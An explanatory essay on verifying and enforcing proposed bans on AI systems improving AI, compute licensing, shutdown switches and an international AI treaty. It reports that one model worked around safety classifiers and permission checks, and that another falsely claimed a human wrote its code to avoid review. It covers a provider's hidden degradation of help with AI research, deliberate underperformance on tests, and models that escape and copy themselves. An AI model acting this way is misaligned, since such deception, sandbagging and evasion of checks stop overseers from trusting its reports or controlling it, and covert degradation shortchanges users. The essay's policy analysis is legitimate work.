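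Most proposals cover only the most advanced chips, and the technology is immature. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warns that an owner could choose not to update a chip's firmware, the built-in software that would contain the control. MIRI therefore wants inspectors to have continuing physical access to chips until better methods exist.

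### A laboratory that lets agents write its training code

A laboratory could hold a training licence and obey its compute limit while its engineers hand more and more of the training software to coding agents based on the company's current model. After six months, agents might write most of the software, which the laboratory then uses to train its next model. Under the 2024 wording, this would be about as clear a breach of the ban as possible.

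A meter on the data centre would miss this breach. Running a language model takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter to process each token (a word or part of a word). If the agents' model had a trillion parameters, processing a hundred billion tokens would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of a training run at the licensing threshold. The meter would not count this as training, because the chips would be running the model to answer requests, as they do for paying customers.

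If AI agents succeeded in improving AI, compute monitoring might show less activity. In a November 2026 video for investors, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, Anthropic explained its search for "compute multipliers", discoveries, such as better algorithms, that let it train the same model with less compute. If agents found a large one, the laboratory's next training run might be small enough to need no licence.

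The first sign would therefore have to come from people. Companies now disclose a good deal voluntarily. In the same video, Anthropic said that its Mythos model had got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human involvement, and that Claude wrote or adapted nearly all the kernels, the small programs that run on the chips. Supporting a new kind of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers months. Under the ban, this statement would have justified an inquiry. Such claims break no law today, but once they could serve as evidence of an offence, companies would stop making them, and the regulator would have to wait for an employee to complain.

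Suppose an engineer does complain, and inspectors arrive. They would find plenty of evidence, nearly all of it in the laboratory's possession.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it could show | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of the training code | The laboratory | Which account submitted each change, and who reviewed it | An agent's work may appear under an engineer's name |
| Logs of the agents' sessions | The laboratory, or the provider if it rents the agents | What people asked for and what the agents wrote | The laboratory could delete logs or stop keeping them |
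| Experiment records | The laboratory | Which changes improved the next model | They may not record who had the idea |
| Bills for agent use | The laboratory, and any outside provider | How heavily each team relies on agents | They do not show what the work was |
| Staff testimony | Employees | Who really made the decisions | Employees may fear for their jobs or know only their own part |

Inspectors looking for a breach may do best to start with bills. Willison describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Inspectors couldn't tell from that figure whether the agents designed experiments or tidied spreadsheets, but they could use a sudden rise in one team's spending to decide whose logs to read.

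The logs could be good evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a public report on the model's safety tests, describes monitoring of the model's work inside the company, which found it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. A company that can find behaviour that rare could presumably also estimate how much of its training code came from agents. A regulator could require the company to keep the logs for several years and give inspectors the originals.

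Labels showing who wrote each piece of code are poor evidence if an AI agent can write the labels itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review. One incident does not show that this is common, but for the labels to be trustworthy, the system that stores the code would have to record its origin automatically.

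The laboratory would then argue that its agents did not have a major role. It might cite the kind of evidence Anthropic gave in the same document for judging Mythos 5 to be below its threshold for dangerous automation of research. Anthropic found that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists, especially senior ones, and that there was no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. Both findings could be true of the imaginary laboratory even if its agents did have a major role. Agents can write most of the code for scientists who are better researchers than they are, and an AI that speeds up progress by half has still contributed a great deal. The measure of pace would be useful, though, if a legislature defined a major role by its effect.

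If the regulator found a breach, it could forbid the laboratory to start another large run until people had rewritten the training software. It could suspend the licence if the laboratory refused, and prosecute managers who had destroyed logs. Deleting the new model would be harsher but would not undo the breach, because an engineer who had read the agents' code could use the same idea in a different program. Sanctions therefore work mainly by deterring other laboratories, and they will deter a laboratory only if it thinks an employee might reveal a breach.

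### Why an illegal training run is easier to catch

A breach of the compute limit would leave the regulator more evidence. Suppose a company without a licence trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a data centre that performs 10^19 operations per second, which takes about ten thousand of the chips that developers commonly used in 2024. The run would last about 35 days, and the chips would draw a great deal of power in a known building throughout. If a separate company operated the data centre, it would know who had rented the chips and would risk its own compute licence by staying silent. A count of operations would be enough to prove the offence, without anyone reading the code. The regulator might stop the run before the model was finished.

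The company could try to hide the run by dividing it among several small data centres, so that no single operator would see the total. To prevent this, MIRI's draft treats machines as a single cluster if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. It also bans clusters of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, roughly a sixth of the level at which ControlAI would require a compute licence. It would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the total above which MIRI would prohibit training.

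### How MIRI would verify a restriction on research

MIRI's restriction covers research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including research that people do themselves. Like the work that ControlAI would ban, this research leaves few physical traces. MIRI proposes to look for it in two places.

Governments could look for breaches by monitoring researchers. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for governments to keep track of. Governments would interview them, run whistleblower programmes and gather intelligence on researchers in other countries. MIRI wants these measures to be non-invasive, but concedes that tracking researchers could lend itself to authoritarian abuse. It thinks this danger is smaller than that of letting a few people control a superintelligence, and suggests limiting the risk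 of abuse through international controls, narrow legal powers and transparency.

Inspectors could also detect a breach in the training runs that remain legal. Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques from an approved list. An unlisted technique in such a run would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. This is the best idea in the scheme, because a laboratory can hide who invented an algorithm but gains little from it until it trains a model with it. However, nobody would monitor runs below 10^22 FLOP, which the largest unmonitored cluster could complete in about a week. Researchers could use many such runs to test ideas in secret, though they could not apply the results at scale without being detected.

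An approved list of methods would not be enough to enforce ControlAI's ban, because it would restrict which methods a laboratory uses, not who or what writes the code. A laboratory could have AI agents write all its training code and still pass inspection if they used only listed methods. But with only known methods available, the laboratory would gain mainly speed and fewer errors from its agents, and much less of the compounding improvement that ControlAI fears. If the aim is to keep AI-driven research from undermining the compute limits, the list may accomplish more than trying to determine whether a person or an AI wrote each line, with less burden on engineers.

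Interviews and whistleblowers would help detect breaches of ControlAI's ban, perhaps more than breaches of MIRI's, because the people who know about a breach all work for a handful of companies. Both become less useful as agents improve. If ten researchers with agents can do the work of a hundred, the regulator has fewer people to question, and fewer of them might object. MIRI wants to halt development before anyone trains an AI that could substantially automate AI research, because once such an AI exists, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. That would take more invasive measures than MIRI's draft contains. A government that adopted either scheme in late 2026 would have to ask whether its country's best agents could already automate that much research.

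### Limits set by the model's provider

A company that sells access to a model can also refuse to let customers use it for AI research, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its reasoning resembled one of the arguments for ControlAI's ban. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe the risk was.

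At first, users would not know when the restriction was affecting their requests. In the original system card, which Willison quotes, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would give less effective help with tasks such as building pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training) or designing AI chips. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers protested the hidden limits within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called them appalling, and the policy analyst Dean Ball called them "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised the next day. It had hidden the limits because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a visible one takes longer to build and blocks more innocent requests.

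Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. According to the card's changelog for 11 June, flagged requests now go to an Opus model, which is less capable than Fable 5, and the applications tell the user about the switch. Programs that connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason, unless their developers opt in to the weaker model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal entirely.

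The episode shows that a provider can restrict help with AI research without a law, but the result would not satisfy ControlAI. The weaker model is also a found system, so a customer who accepts it still gets an AI's help in building AI. More importantly, the restriction applies to customers, while the breach that worries ControlAI most happens inside the company that owns the best model. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI made this criticism at the time, pointing out that Anthropic still let its own staff use the model for frontier research.

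Howard, who opposes slowing AI down, argued that a company sincere about doing so would deny its best model to its own researchers and let everyone else use it, and that the frontier then could not advance. But a competitor could use that model to build a better one, which Anthropic's researchers would be free to use to build the next. Howard's complaint about the exemption for a company's own researchers is still sound, and only a rule from outside the company is likely to remove it.

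A regulator could use the technology behind the restriction. Anthropic has built classifiers, which are programs that flag requests for work on frontier model development. If a laboratory ran similar classifiers over its internal agent logs, inspectors would have a list of the sessions most worth reading. The list would include many innocent sessions, because Anthropic put broad coverage ahead of precision to release Fable 5 sooner. It also would not help catch a laboratory that hid part of its logs or ran another developer's downloadable model on undeclared computers.

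### Who should hold the shutdown switch

When ControlAI announced *A Narrow Path*, one forum user wondered whether companies would use the shutdown mechanisms in time. Shutting down a model would be expensive for the developer and the cloud provider, so both might hesitate. The user suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if it shut them down needlessly. The user added that the plan's chip controls were probably meant to achieve this, and that shutdown by the companies was a stopgap until such chips were common.

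The worry is reasonable, especially for a model that has escaped and may be copying itself, when an hour's delay could matter. Moving the switch to a regulator would solve only part of the problem, because a regulator that might have to pay for a lost day at a large AI company could also hesitate. The money would therefore have to come from general public funds rather than the agency's own budget. A remote switch for many data centres would also be an attractive target for hackers and hostile governments. One compromise would leave the switch with the companies, require them to use it within minutes of an order, and make the penalty for delay larger than the cost of the shutdown.

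The US export restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 suggests that a government order can work quickly. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card, says access to both models stopped on 12 June, after the government's directive. But *The Bomb They Built* (Wright, 2026), a commentary on Wright's company's website, dates the Commerce Secretary's letter to 13 June. Both accounts are secondhand. According to Wright, Anthropic disabled the models for every customer worldwide, not just for foreign nationals. The government had acted on another company's claim to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and Anthropic objected that the problem was narrow.

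If Wright is right, a government without a switch of its own still got a shutdown far wider than its stated concern seemed to require. A cabinet member also made the decision, which is what the plan's independent regulator is meant to prevent. A right to damages would help here because it would have made the government defend its evidence in court. Neither the letter nor a switch for customers' access would affect agents working inside a laboratory.

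British MPs have proposed making data centres install equipment for government-directed shutdowns, according to Okoone's *MPs propose establishing a legal “kill switch” for rogue AI systems*. Operators would have to hold regular emergency exercises and, after a real shutdown, analyse the incident and show that they had adequate safeguards before resuming. The exercises are sensible whoever controls the shutdown, because an operator that has never practised may find that it cannot stop one model without cutting off every other customer in the data centre.

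If a laboratory's agents are writing its training code, the regulator should order it not to start its next large training run, rather than use an emergency switch to turn off its data centre. The regulator would usually have days or weeks before that run, and the order would cost the company much less than a shutdown.

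## How would the treaty and the international commission work, and when would the bans end?

A national regulator can stop a training run only in its own country. If one government banned AIs from improving AIs and its neighbour did not, a company could move just its research laboratory across the border. *A Narrow Path* therefore proposes a treaty in Phase 0 and permanent international institutions in Phase 1, which should keep the rules in place when states compete or someone tries to break them in secret.

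### What states would promise

In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Miotti said that the Phase 1 oversight body would check whether each country enforces the safety conditions and runs its own licensing regime. States would in effect promise one another to do these things in the Phase 0 treaty. Each state would keep its own regulator and courts, but would be obliged to the others to have a law as strict as theirs.

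Countries could pass similar laws and still enforce different limits. Negotiators can prevent this for the licences by writing a number of FLOP into the treaty, but the ban on AIs improving AIs has no such number. If American courts decided that an AI had a "major role" once it wrote half of the training code, and Chinese courts set the line at nine-tenths, both governments could claim to be complying with the treaty while Chinese laboratories moved much faster. States would need to agree on a shared test, or on a body that would define "major role" for all of them.

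Miotti avoided the problem in his 2023 draft treaty by prohibiting AI above a fixed amount of compute. He drew on two older treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, while the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits chemical weapons for every member. The draft's moratorium follows the chemical treaty. The draft also commits each state to negotiate in good faith on ending an AI arms race, which closely follows the nuclear treaty's disarmament clause. That clause is a poor model, since all five states still have their weapons more than half a century later.

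On his blog dw2, Wood argues that the agreement has to start with the US and China, the countries most likely to produce superintelligence, and then quickly extend to others such as Japan, Russia, India and the EU. He expects leaders to sign out of self-interest, because nobody benefits from winning a suicidal race and they would keep control of everything else at home. This will persuade leaders who believe that superintelligence would escape anyone's control, but those who think their own country could control it will see the treaty as giving up a lead. MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledges that the US would be giving up a lead, that industry and financial markets would suffer losses, and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

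If states sign the treaty in Phase 0 but create the oversight body in Phase 1, they would at first have to rely on each other's word and their own intelligence services to know whether others were complying. An audience member at Wood's 2024 discussion raised a related worry, that one or two states or people might already have taken lasting control of the world by the time the early phases were complete. Robert Whitfield, who chairs the One World Trust, answered that governments could begin work on Phase 1 before completing Phase 0, though pausing development had to come first. His answer is sensible, and inspection is the work that most needs to start early.

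### The commission and its vetoes

Miotti compares the proposed International AI Safety Commission to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. The commission would track the world's compute as the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium, and would help states monitor one another.

Miotti admits that the comparison has limits. A nuclear weapon does harm through misuse or accident, whereas he expects advanced AI to behave more like an adversary. The commission would have to catch most breaches during training, because once a model that can copy itself is finished, it may be too late to act. Nuclear inspectors can still seal a store of undeclared plutonium after they find it.

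Inspectors could find data centres without new technology, because the sites are big and use a lot of electricity. In 2024 researchers were building prototypes of chips that could check whether a training run was authorised, whether the developer's licence was still valid and how much compute the run used. Miotti thinks such chips would give inspectors a much clearer view than they have of nuclear programmes, though the chips would not show who wrote the training code.

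When Gus Docker asked him in an interview how the US and China could agree to any of this, Miotti pointed to the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the worldwide rejection of human cloning. The last two are weaker precedents than he suggests. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it. The US Congress never passed a federal ban on human cloning. Restraint on cloning probably owes a lot to doctors' reluctance and a lack of paying customers, neither of which would hold back AI companies.

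According to a passage of the plan that an audience member quoted at Wood's discussion, Phase 1 would have an Executive Board "analogous to the UN Security Council". Major member states and supranational organisations would be permanent members, each with a veto, and a Council would elect the other members by a two-thirds majority. The audience member objected that the veto would make wide compliance impossible to secure and would leave all other states economically marginal.

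The real Security Council's record supports the objection. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) counts seven draft resolutions blocked by vetoes in 2024, the most since 1986. Russia cast four of the eight vetoes, the US three and China one, so the states whose cooperation an AI treaty needs most are also willing to use a veto. Many of those vetoes concerned wars, and a board that dealt with technical limits might see fewer vetoes. But a permanent member would be most tempted to use its veto when inspectors accused one of its own laboratories.

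More permanent members would make the problem worse. If each had a 10% chance of vetoing a given proposal, independently of the others, the proposal would survive 59% of the time with five permanent members but only 35% of the time with ten. Vetoes would seriously weaken compute thresholds, because the board would have to lower them repeatedly to keep up with better algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a veto that delayed the cuts for three years would leave the threshold 27 times too high.

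Negotiators could reduce this danger by changing what happens when the board does nothing. The treaty could lower the threshold every year unless the board voted to stop, and a state that wanted the stricter limit could veto that decision. Inspections could likewise go ahead unless the board cancelled them.

*Article III* of another draft treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, shows how a commission without vetoes might work. Its executive council would seek consensus for 24 hours and, failing that, decide by a majority of members present and voting. Urgent changes could take effect immediately and last thirty days without the council's approval. Such a body could keep up with changes in algorithms, but the US and China would each have to accept being outvoted by other states on an industry they consider vital.

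As a compromise, Whitfield suggested that states first sign a treaty that keeps vetoes and is good enough for Phase 0, then negotiate a stronger one later. He thought they could agree on a treaty much more quickly if it kept vetoes. He compared the second treaty to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The history of that plan supports his sequence, because it would have denied any state a veto over punishments and failed partly because the Soviet Union refused to accept this. The risk is that states with vetoes would have little reason to give them up later. The permanent members of the Security Council have kept theirs for eighty years.

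Someone would also have to decide disputed cases, and neither of the bodies Miotti described in the interview is a court. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, has a similar set of institutions but includes an adjudication mechanism alongside its council, scientific commission, monitoring agency and joint laboratory. The ban on AIs improving AIs particularly needs such a mechanism, because a tribunal whose judgments bound every member could give "major role" the same meaning everywhere. Its judges would also have to give reasons, unlike a board of governments.

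### What GUARD may do that others may not

Miotti compares GUARD (the Global Unit for AI Research and Development) to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that mostly European states run jointly. GUARD would carry out the riskiest and potentially most useful AI research under the kind of security governments use for national secrets, and it could do more advanced work than the rules allow private companies to do. A country that felt held back by the treaty could join this shared project and would have less reason to start a secret one.

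Miotti did not say in the interview whether GUARD could use AIs to improve AIs. If it could, the world's most advanced research would rely on a method that the plan considers too dangerous for anyone else. If it could not, a state that broke the treaty and automated its research might overtake it. GUARD's secure buildings would not be enough to justify an exception, because Miotti's case for the ban is that people could not follow what the machines were doing, which would be just as true of GUARD's scientists. GUARD should therefore start under the same ban as everyone else, and outside inspectors should have to approve any exception.

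One reader raised a similar objection in 2023. Miotti's papers of that year proposed a multinational consortium that would be exempt from the compute cap, but his draft treaty left it out. The reader agreed with leaving it out, arguing that if nobody knows how to build a safe general AI, it does not matter whether a company, an army or an international organisation builds it. The objection applies less to GUARD, which aims for controllable transformative AI and not superintelligence. But nobody can yet predict which projects would stop short of superintelligence, and GUARD would be working closest to it.

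Miotti promises GUARD would share its results with signatory states once it had proved the results safe. Docker asked why a country such as Nigeria should believe this, when growth might come faster outside the treaty and many of GUARD's discoveries would have military uses. Miotti conceded the problem was real. A far stronger version of AlphaFold, covering most of chemistry and biology, would not threaten anyone by itself, but it could help someone design a new pathogen. He suggested GUARD might release such a system only to participating governments, or through some other restricted channel.

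That answer leaves the Nigerian government depending on whoever decides what is too dangerous to share. If the Executive Board decided, any permanent member could veto a release, and states that already had strong AI industries would control what the others received. Miotti mentions no formula for dividing the benefits. A treaty could make a firmer commitment, such as giving every member a fixed share of GUARD's computing time or a right to each tool that passes an agreed safety test. Without such a commitment, a poorer country would give up some of its freedom to develop AI without knowing what it would get in return.

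A commenter on the announcement of *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD could fund itself as AI companies do, by selling shares and subscriptions to its models. The commenter thought this would make the industry more willing to accept the plan, make GUARD more productive, and shorten the dangerous period of the arms race. Subscriptions might work, especially if members paid less than outsiders. Selling shares would be a mistake, because investors would press for early releases, which is the pressure a public laboratory is supposed to remove, and the richest countries' funds would probably own most of the shares. CERN's members pay according to their national income, and *If Anyone Builds It* proposes something similar for its treaty body, with contributions based on the UN's scale, subject to a minimum and maximum.

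### States that stay out or defect

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the race towards superintelligence a coordination problem. No state gains from building a machine that goes rogue, but AI has benefits and no state wants to fall behind its rivals. A state might therefore refuse to join a treaty, leave it, or stay in and cheat.

To counter all three, Miotti proposes rewards for members, and monitoring and sanctions for states that break the rules. Members could also restrict the supply of advanced chips, because most of the companies that make them are in a few countries that would probably have to join for the treaty to work. A country without access to new chips would have to rely on its existing stock or on smuggling.

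Chip restrictions would slow a country that stayed out of the treaty, but would not stop it. Its researchers could still design their own hardware and develop better algorithms, which reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs. A country with little compute would probably take many years to overcome the members' advantage this way. The more immediate risk is that firms outside the treaty could undercut firms inside it because they would not have to pay to follow safety rules. Governments would hear complaints from their own companies long before anyone came near superintelligence.

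North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb less than four years later, in October 2006, despite sanctions and years of talks. A country that left an AI treaty with large data centres and a strong AI industry already in place would need much less time to develop banned systems, since it would not have to build a new kind of factory. Long notice periods for withdrawal would therefore be of limited use unless inspectors stayed throughout.

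Despite the danger of nuclear war, Miotti does not rule out force. He says that states should test the cooperative route before "going for the war route". But the threat of force could also weaken the treaty. A country that suspected another of running a forbidden project might sabotage that project. If it doubted that sabotage would work, and had enough chips of its own, it might abandon the treaty and join the race. It would therefore be at least as valuable for inspections to clear innocent countries quickly as to catch guilty ones.

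### How the treaty might fail in China

In 2025 a critic in a contest to find faults in the plan analyzed what would happen if China signed the treaty. The critic focused on the officials and companies who would have to carry out the promise, whereas many studies of AI treaties treat each state as a single actor with a single set of interests. The critic found four weaknesses.

China's regulators lack the independence that the plan requires. They come under pressure from central government, local governments and business. The critic's examples include attempts in the early 2000s to regulate the power industry independently, and the authorities' decision in 2020 to halt the payment company Ant Group's share sale days before trading was due to start. The two bodies that lead on AI, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology, tend to enforce rules in bursts that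 follow the Party's priorities. A regulator might begin by applying the treaty faithfully, then let a company under-report one training run, then accept the results of a test on which a model had deliberately underperformed. Eventually a laboratory could approach superintelligence while the regulator was unaware or complicit.

The critic argues that the treaty should require competent regulators whose work outsiders can check, and drop its requirement that they be independent. This follows the example of civil nuclear power in China, where IAEA inspectors work alongside the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. Both agencies belong to ministries under Party leadership, but the critic regards the arrangement as a success by most accounts. The change would improve the plan everywhere, because regulators in democracies may not be independent either. When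 the US government restricted Anthropic's models in 2026, for example, a cabinet member made the decision. The proposal suits compute limits better than the ban on AIs improving AIs, though, because nuclear inspectors mostly measure material, and nobody can measure an AI's role in research that way.

Local governments pose a different problem, because they carry out much of the daily enforcement of Beijing's rules, and local officials' careers depend on growth, investment and prestige. Under China's air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling air-quality monitors and delaying enforcement, until the central government sent its own inspection teams. A province might protect an AI company in the same way. The critic mentions the speech-recognition firm iFlytek in Anhui and the cloud computing centres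 of Guizhou as examples of regional favourites. Local officials might also ignore data centres that failed to check their customers.

The critic suggests more international verification, along with equipment and training for local officials, which would also let the international body see how those officials work. Evidence from other Chinese industries suggests that central control might help. Researchers have found that greater involvement of Party members goes along with more transparent food-safety regulation and more credible corporate governance, although the Party may simply be more active in places that are already better run. The critic admits that more central control conflicts with the plan's aim of having independent regulators. The concern about local enforcement applies to any country whose regions compete for data centres, including the US, where a governor may value a new facility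 far more than an inspector in Washington does.

Chinese laboratories could also exploit loopholes. The plan relies partly on companies to monitor themselves, but the critic argues that many Chinese firms have weak internal controls. The retailer Pinduoduo, for example, built apps that used flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps, and its oversight bodies lacked both the independence and the technical skill to prevent it. The critic imagines a laboratory that trains several models below the compute threshold, partly on grey-market chips, passes an audit, and then merges them into one far more capable system. This probably would not work, because developers do not know how to combine small models into one as good as a single large training run would produce. Training one model in stages, each below the threshold, would be much more practical, but the treaty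 could prevent this by counting all the compute ever used to train a model.

The critic proposes technical measures for this problem. Chips could log copies of a model's parameters during training, and inspectors could check that the declared training record leads to the finished model. These measures would be useful in any country, since every laboratory has the same reason to evade a threshold. They would need honest data-centre operators and chipmakers, so the critic also suggests using the Party committees that already exist inside Chinese firms. Other countries have no equivalent, and because the committees answer to the Party, they would enforce the treaty only as long as the Party wanted them to.

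The critic therefore considers national incentives the greatest danger. In 2025 China could not make the best AI chips at scale, which gave it a reason to comply and keep its access to foreign markets. As Chinese factories improve, sanctions will hurt China less. The US, which designs the most advanced chips, already has less to lose from defecting. If either country began to support a secret laboratory, the other would probably do the same, and the treaty would collapse. In Phase 1, the plan addresses defection by states, but the critic thinks this is too late, since governments will weigh the benefits and drawbacks before they sign.

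So the rewards and penalties should be part of the first treaty. The critic's list includes trade restrictions, access to advanced chips with built-in controls, senior roles in GUARD, exclusive use of the best tested models, and an early promise to share the wealth if a member develops a safe and highly profitable general AI. The advice applies even more to the US than to China. Access to chips isn't much of a reward for the country that designs them, so American leaders would need another reason to join, such as confidence that inspectors could verify China's compliance.

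The critic did not rule out China as a partner, and thought that the US and its leading laboratories might currently be the larger obstacle. If China's central leadership were committed to the treaty, it could impose the rules on laboratories more forcefully than a divided government could. Publicly assuming that China would act in bad faith could also make it more likely to do so.

### A science of intelligence

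Phase 2 would begin when the bans and institutions were secure. *A Narrow Path* calls for a science of intelligence, a way to measure it, and AI that is safe by design.

Miotti would start by comparing AIs with people, as he proposed for the licensing regime, and recording where the AIs fail. A government might learn, for example, whether an AI could do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job. Over time, researchers would develop a theory that explained the measurements and predicted a system's abilities before anyone built it.

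Docker doubted that science works in this order. The steam engine came before the theory that explained it, and engineers usually improve a product by watching it fail. Miotti replied that this is acceptable when a failure destroys one factory, but that a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from the mistake. He added that measurement can begin without a grand theory, which narrows their disagreement. For the dangerous cases he preferred the example of the first atomic bomb, whose designers could calculate whether it might ignite the atmosphere because they understood the physics. But designers with a theory can still be wrong, as in the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, which released about two and a half times the predicted energy.

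A scale of intelligence based on animals and people has fixed points up to human level and none above it. The temperature scale did not have this problem, because early thermometer makers could fix it with events that anyone could repeat, such as ice melting and water boiling. Researchers could learn to say confidently that a system was better than most salespeople and still not know how much better it would have to be to overpower everyone. They would have to extrapolate above human level, where mistakes matter most.

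The theory could also help people build what the plan forbids. If scientists understood which designs and data produce intelligence, a state that had left the treaty could use their work to reach superintelligence with less compute. GUARD might need to keep parts of the theory secret, which would slow the science and make it harder to trust that the benefits were being shared.

Safe-by-design AI would come with a precise specification of what it may and may not do. Engineers already write mathematical proofs that certain programs, including some software for military helicopters and nuclear plants, behave as specified. Miotti suggests starting with core components, or with proofs that hold only under stated assumptions, such as a system having a fixed amount of compute and no internet access. He hopes that narrow AIs built to prove theorems will reduce the cost. Someone would have to write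 down what counts as harm, which for a general assistant may be harder than the proof.

Wood wants governments to make measuring intelligence an urgent priority instead of leaving it to a later phase. He is right, because regulators will badly need the measurements in the earlier phases, and the research does not require a finished treaty.

### When the bans would end

The plan's executive summary says that its measures should prevent superintelligence "for the next 20 years". It does not say that the bans would then expire or give a test for lifting them, and Miotti gave no test in the interview. He did agree when Docker suggested that nobody should develop superintelligence until the problems of understanding and aligning it are solved, and that 20 years was a figure for people to unite around. On this reading, the 20 years are a standard for judging whether the measures are strong enough,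 and the bans would last until scientists had solved the problems. Since Phase 2 aims for transformative AI that stays under human control, the ban on superintelligence might never end.

Not all of the bans would need to be lifted. A developer who learned to predict and limit a general system would satisfy the ban on unbounded AI without any change in the law. But the ban on AIs improving AIs forbids a method, so a company that used AI to design a successor would break it even if it could prove the successor was harmless. This ban therefore most needs an explicit test for when it should end, and "A Narrow Path" does not give one. The table lists some tests that a treaty could adopt.

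| Ban | Possible test for relaxing it | Weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| AIs improving AIs | Scientists predict the abilities of several successive AI-built models correctly before training | A sudden breakthrough could make the next prediction wrong |
| AIs able to break out | Proof that the containment would hold against any system of a measured level | Needs a reliable measure of hacking ability |
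| Unbounded AI | None needed; a system that its developer can bound complies | Depends on how complete the list of dangers is |
| Superintelligence | Proof that people could control it, followed by a separate political decision | Nobody knows what such a proof would look like |

It is also unclear who would decide when the bans end. If the Executive Board decided, any permanent member could veto the lifting of a ban under an indefinite treaty, or the renewal of a treaty that expired after 20 years. The state most eager to build superintelligence would have the strongest reason to veto renewal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years and let a majority of its members decide on extending it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. An AI treaty with a fixed term should also let a majority decide on renewal, with no vetoes.

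MIRI's proposal has no fixed term. States would hold back superintelligence until people could develop it safely, which might take decades. In a forum debate, some readers complained that the proposal had no exit plan. One participant replied that an international body could decide once developers produced credible safety cases, and that anything more specific would be guesswork today. The reply is fair about the details, but the conditions for the decision, such as independent review and a published argument, do not depend on future science and would be easier to agree on before a company asked for permission. Scholefield and colleagues propose a more flexible treaty that would let safety institutes pause development when they found unacceptable risks, so the restriction would depend on evidence about particular models from the start.

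Wood proposed that states begin with specific prohibitions like those in Phase 0 and adjust them as the science of intelligence develops. They would tighten the rules and pause all significant improvement in AI if the science went badly, or let a single international body work towards superintelligence if it went well. He also answered the objection that no pause could last because the necessary hardware and methods will spread. He argued that narrow AIs could improve monitoring as fast as training improves, that wider understanding of the danger would make more people willing to report secret projects, and that the benefits of safer AI would make the dangerous kind less tempting. The claim about monitoring is the least certain, because monitoring tools can measure compute but may not reveal a new algorithm.

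If the science still had not succeeded after 20 years, the treaty's members would have to choose between extending the bans and accepting the risk the bans were meant to prevent. Extending them would become harder each year, as better algorithms and cheaper chips let more people build a dangerous model. Another commenter on the plan wanted to add a later phase of human intelligence augmentation, such as medical or genetic ways of making people cleverer. Cleverer researchers might solve the problem of control where today's have failed. But children with enhanced abilities would take about 20 years to grow up, so governments that chose a genetic method would have to begin long before they knew whether the rest of the plan had worked.

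## How was the plan received, and what came of it?

The first people to comment on *A Narrow Path* mostly shared its goal but argued about its methods. ControlAI's announcement also appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, where a handful of readers replied in detail. One called the executive summary "essentially right". Another saw the plan as a variant of the proposed Manhattan Project for AI, with a ban on competitors and more concern for long-term stability. That comparison fits GUARD better than the plan as a whole, since most of the plan's rules are meant to stop projects. The critic of the ban on AIs improving AIs wanted the plan to rely more on reacting to dangers as they appeared.

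Many regular users of the site had worried about extinction from AI for years, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a legislator or a company would react. Their doubts are more informative because these users were inclined to be sympathetic.

### A check of the introduction's sources

One reader asked whether the plan's introduction tries to describe the world accurately or mainly to persuade, and looked up the evidence for four of its factual claims.

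| Claim | Evidence offered | The reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recent history shows that people can create an AI to rival humanity | An article whose author gave ChatGPT an IQ test in March 2023 and put its score at 155 | The source does not support the claim |
| There are public statements that superintelligence is a matter of when, not if | An essay by the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, and an announcement of research grants | Passes |
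| A claim that depends on "reasonable" estimates, apparently of cost | None | Fails for lack of a source |
| There is broad recognition that AI could cause extinction | Remarks by politicians, two open letters, a statement by Sam Altman, a report for the US government and two overviews | Mostly passes |

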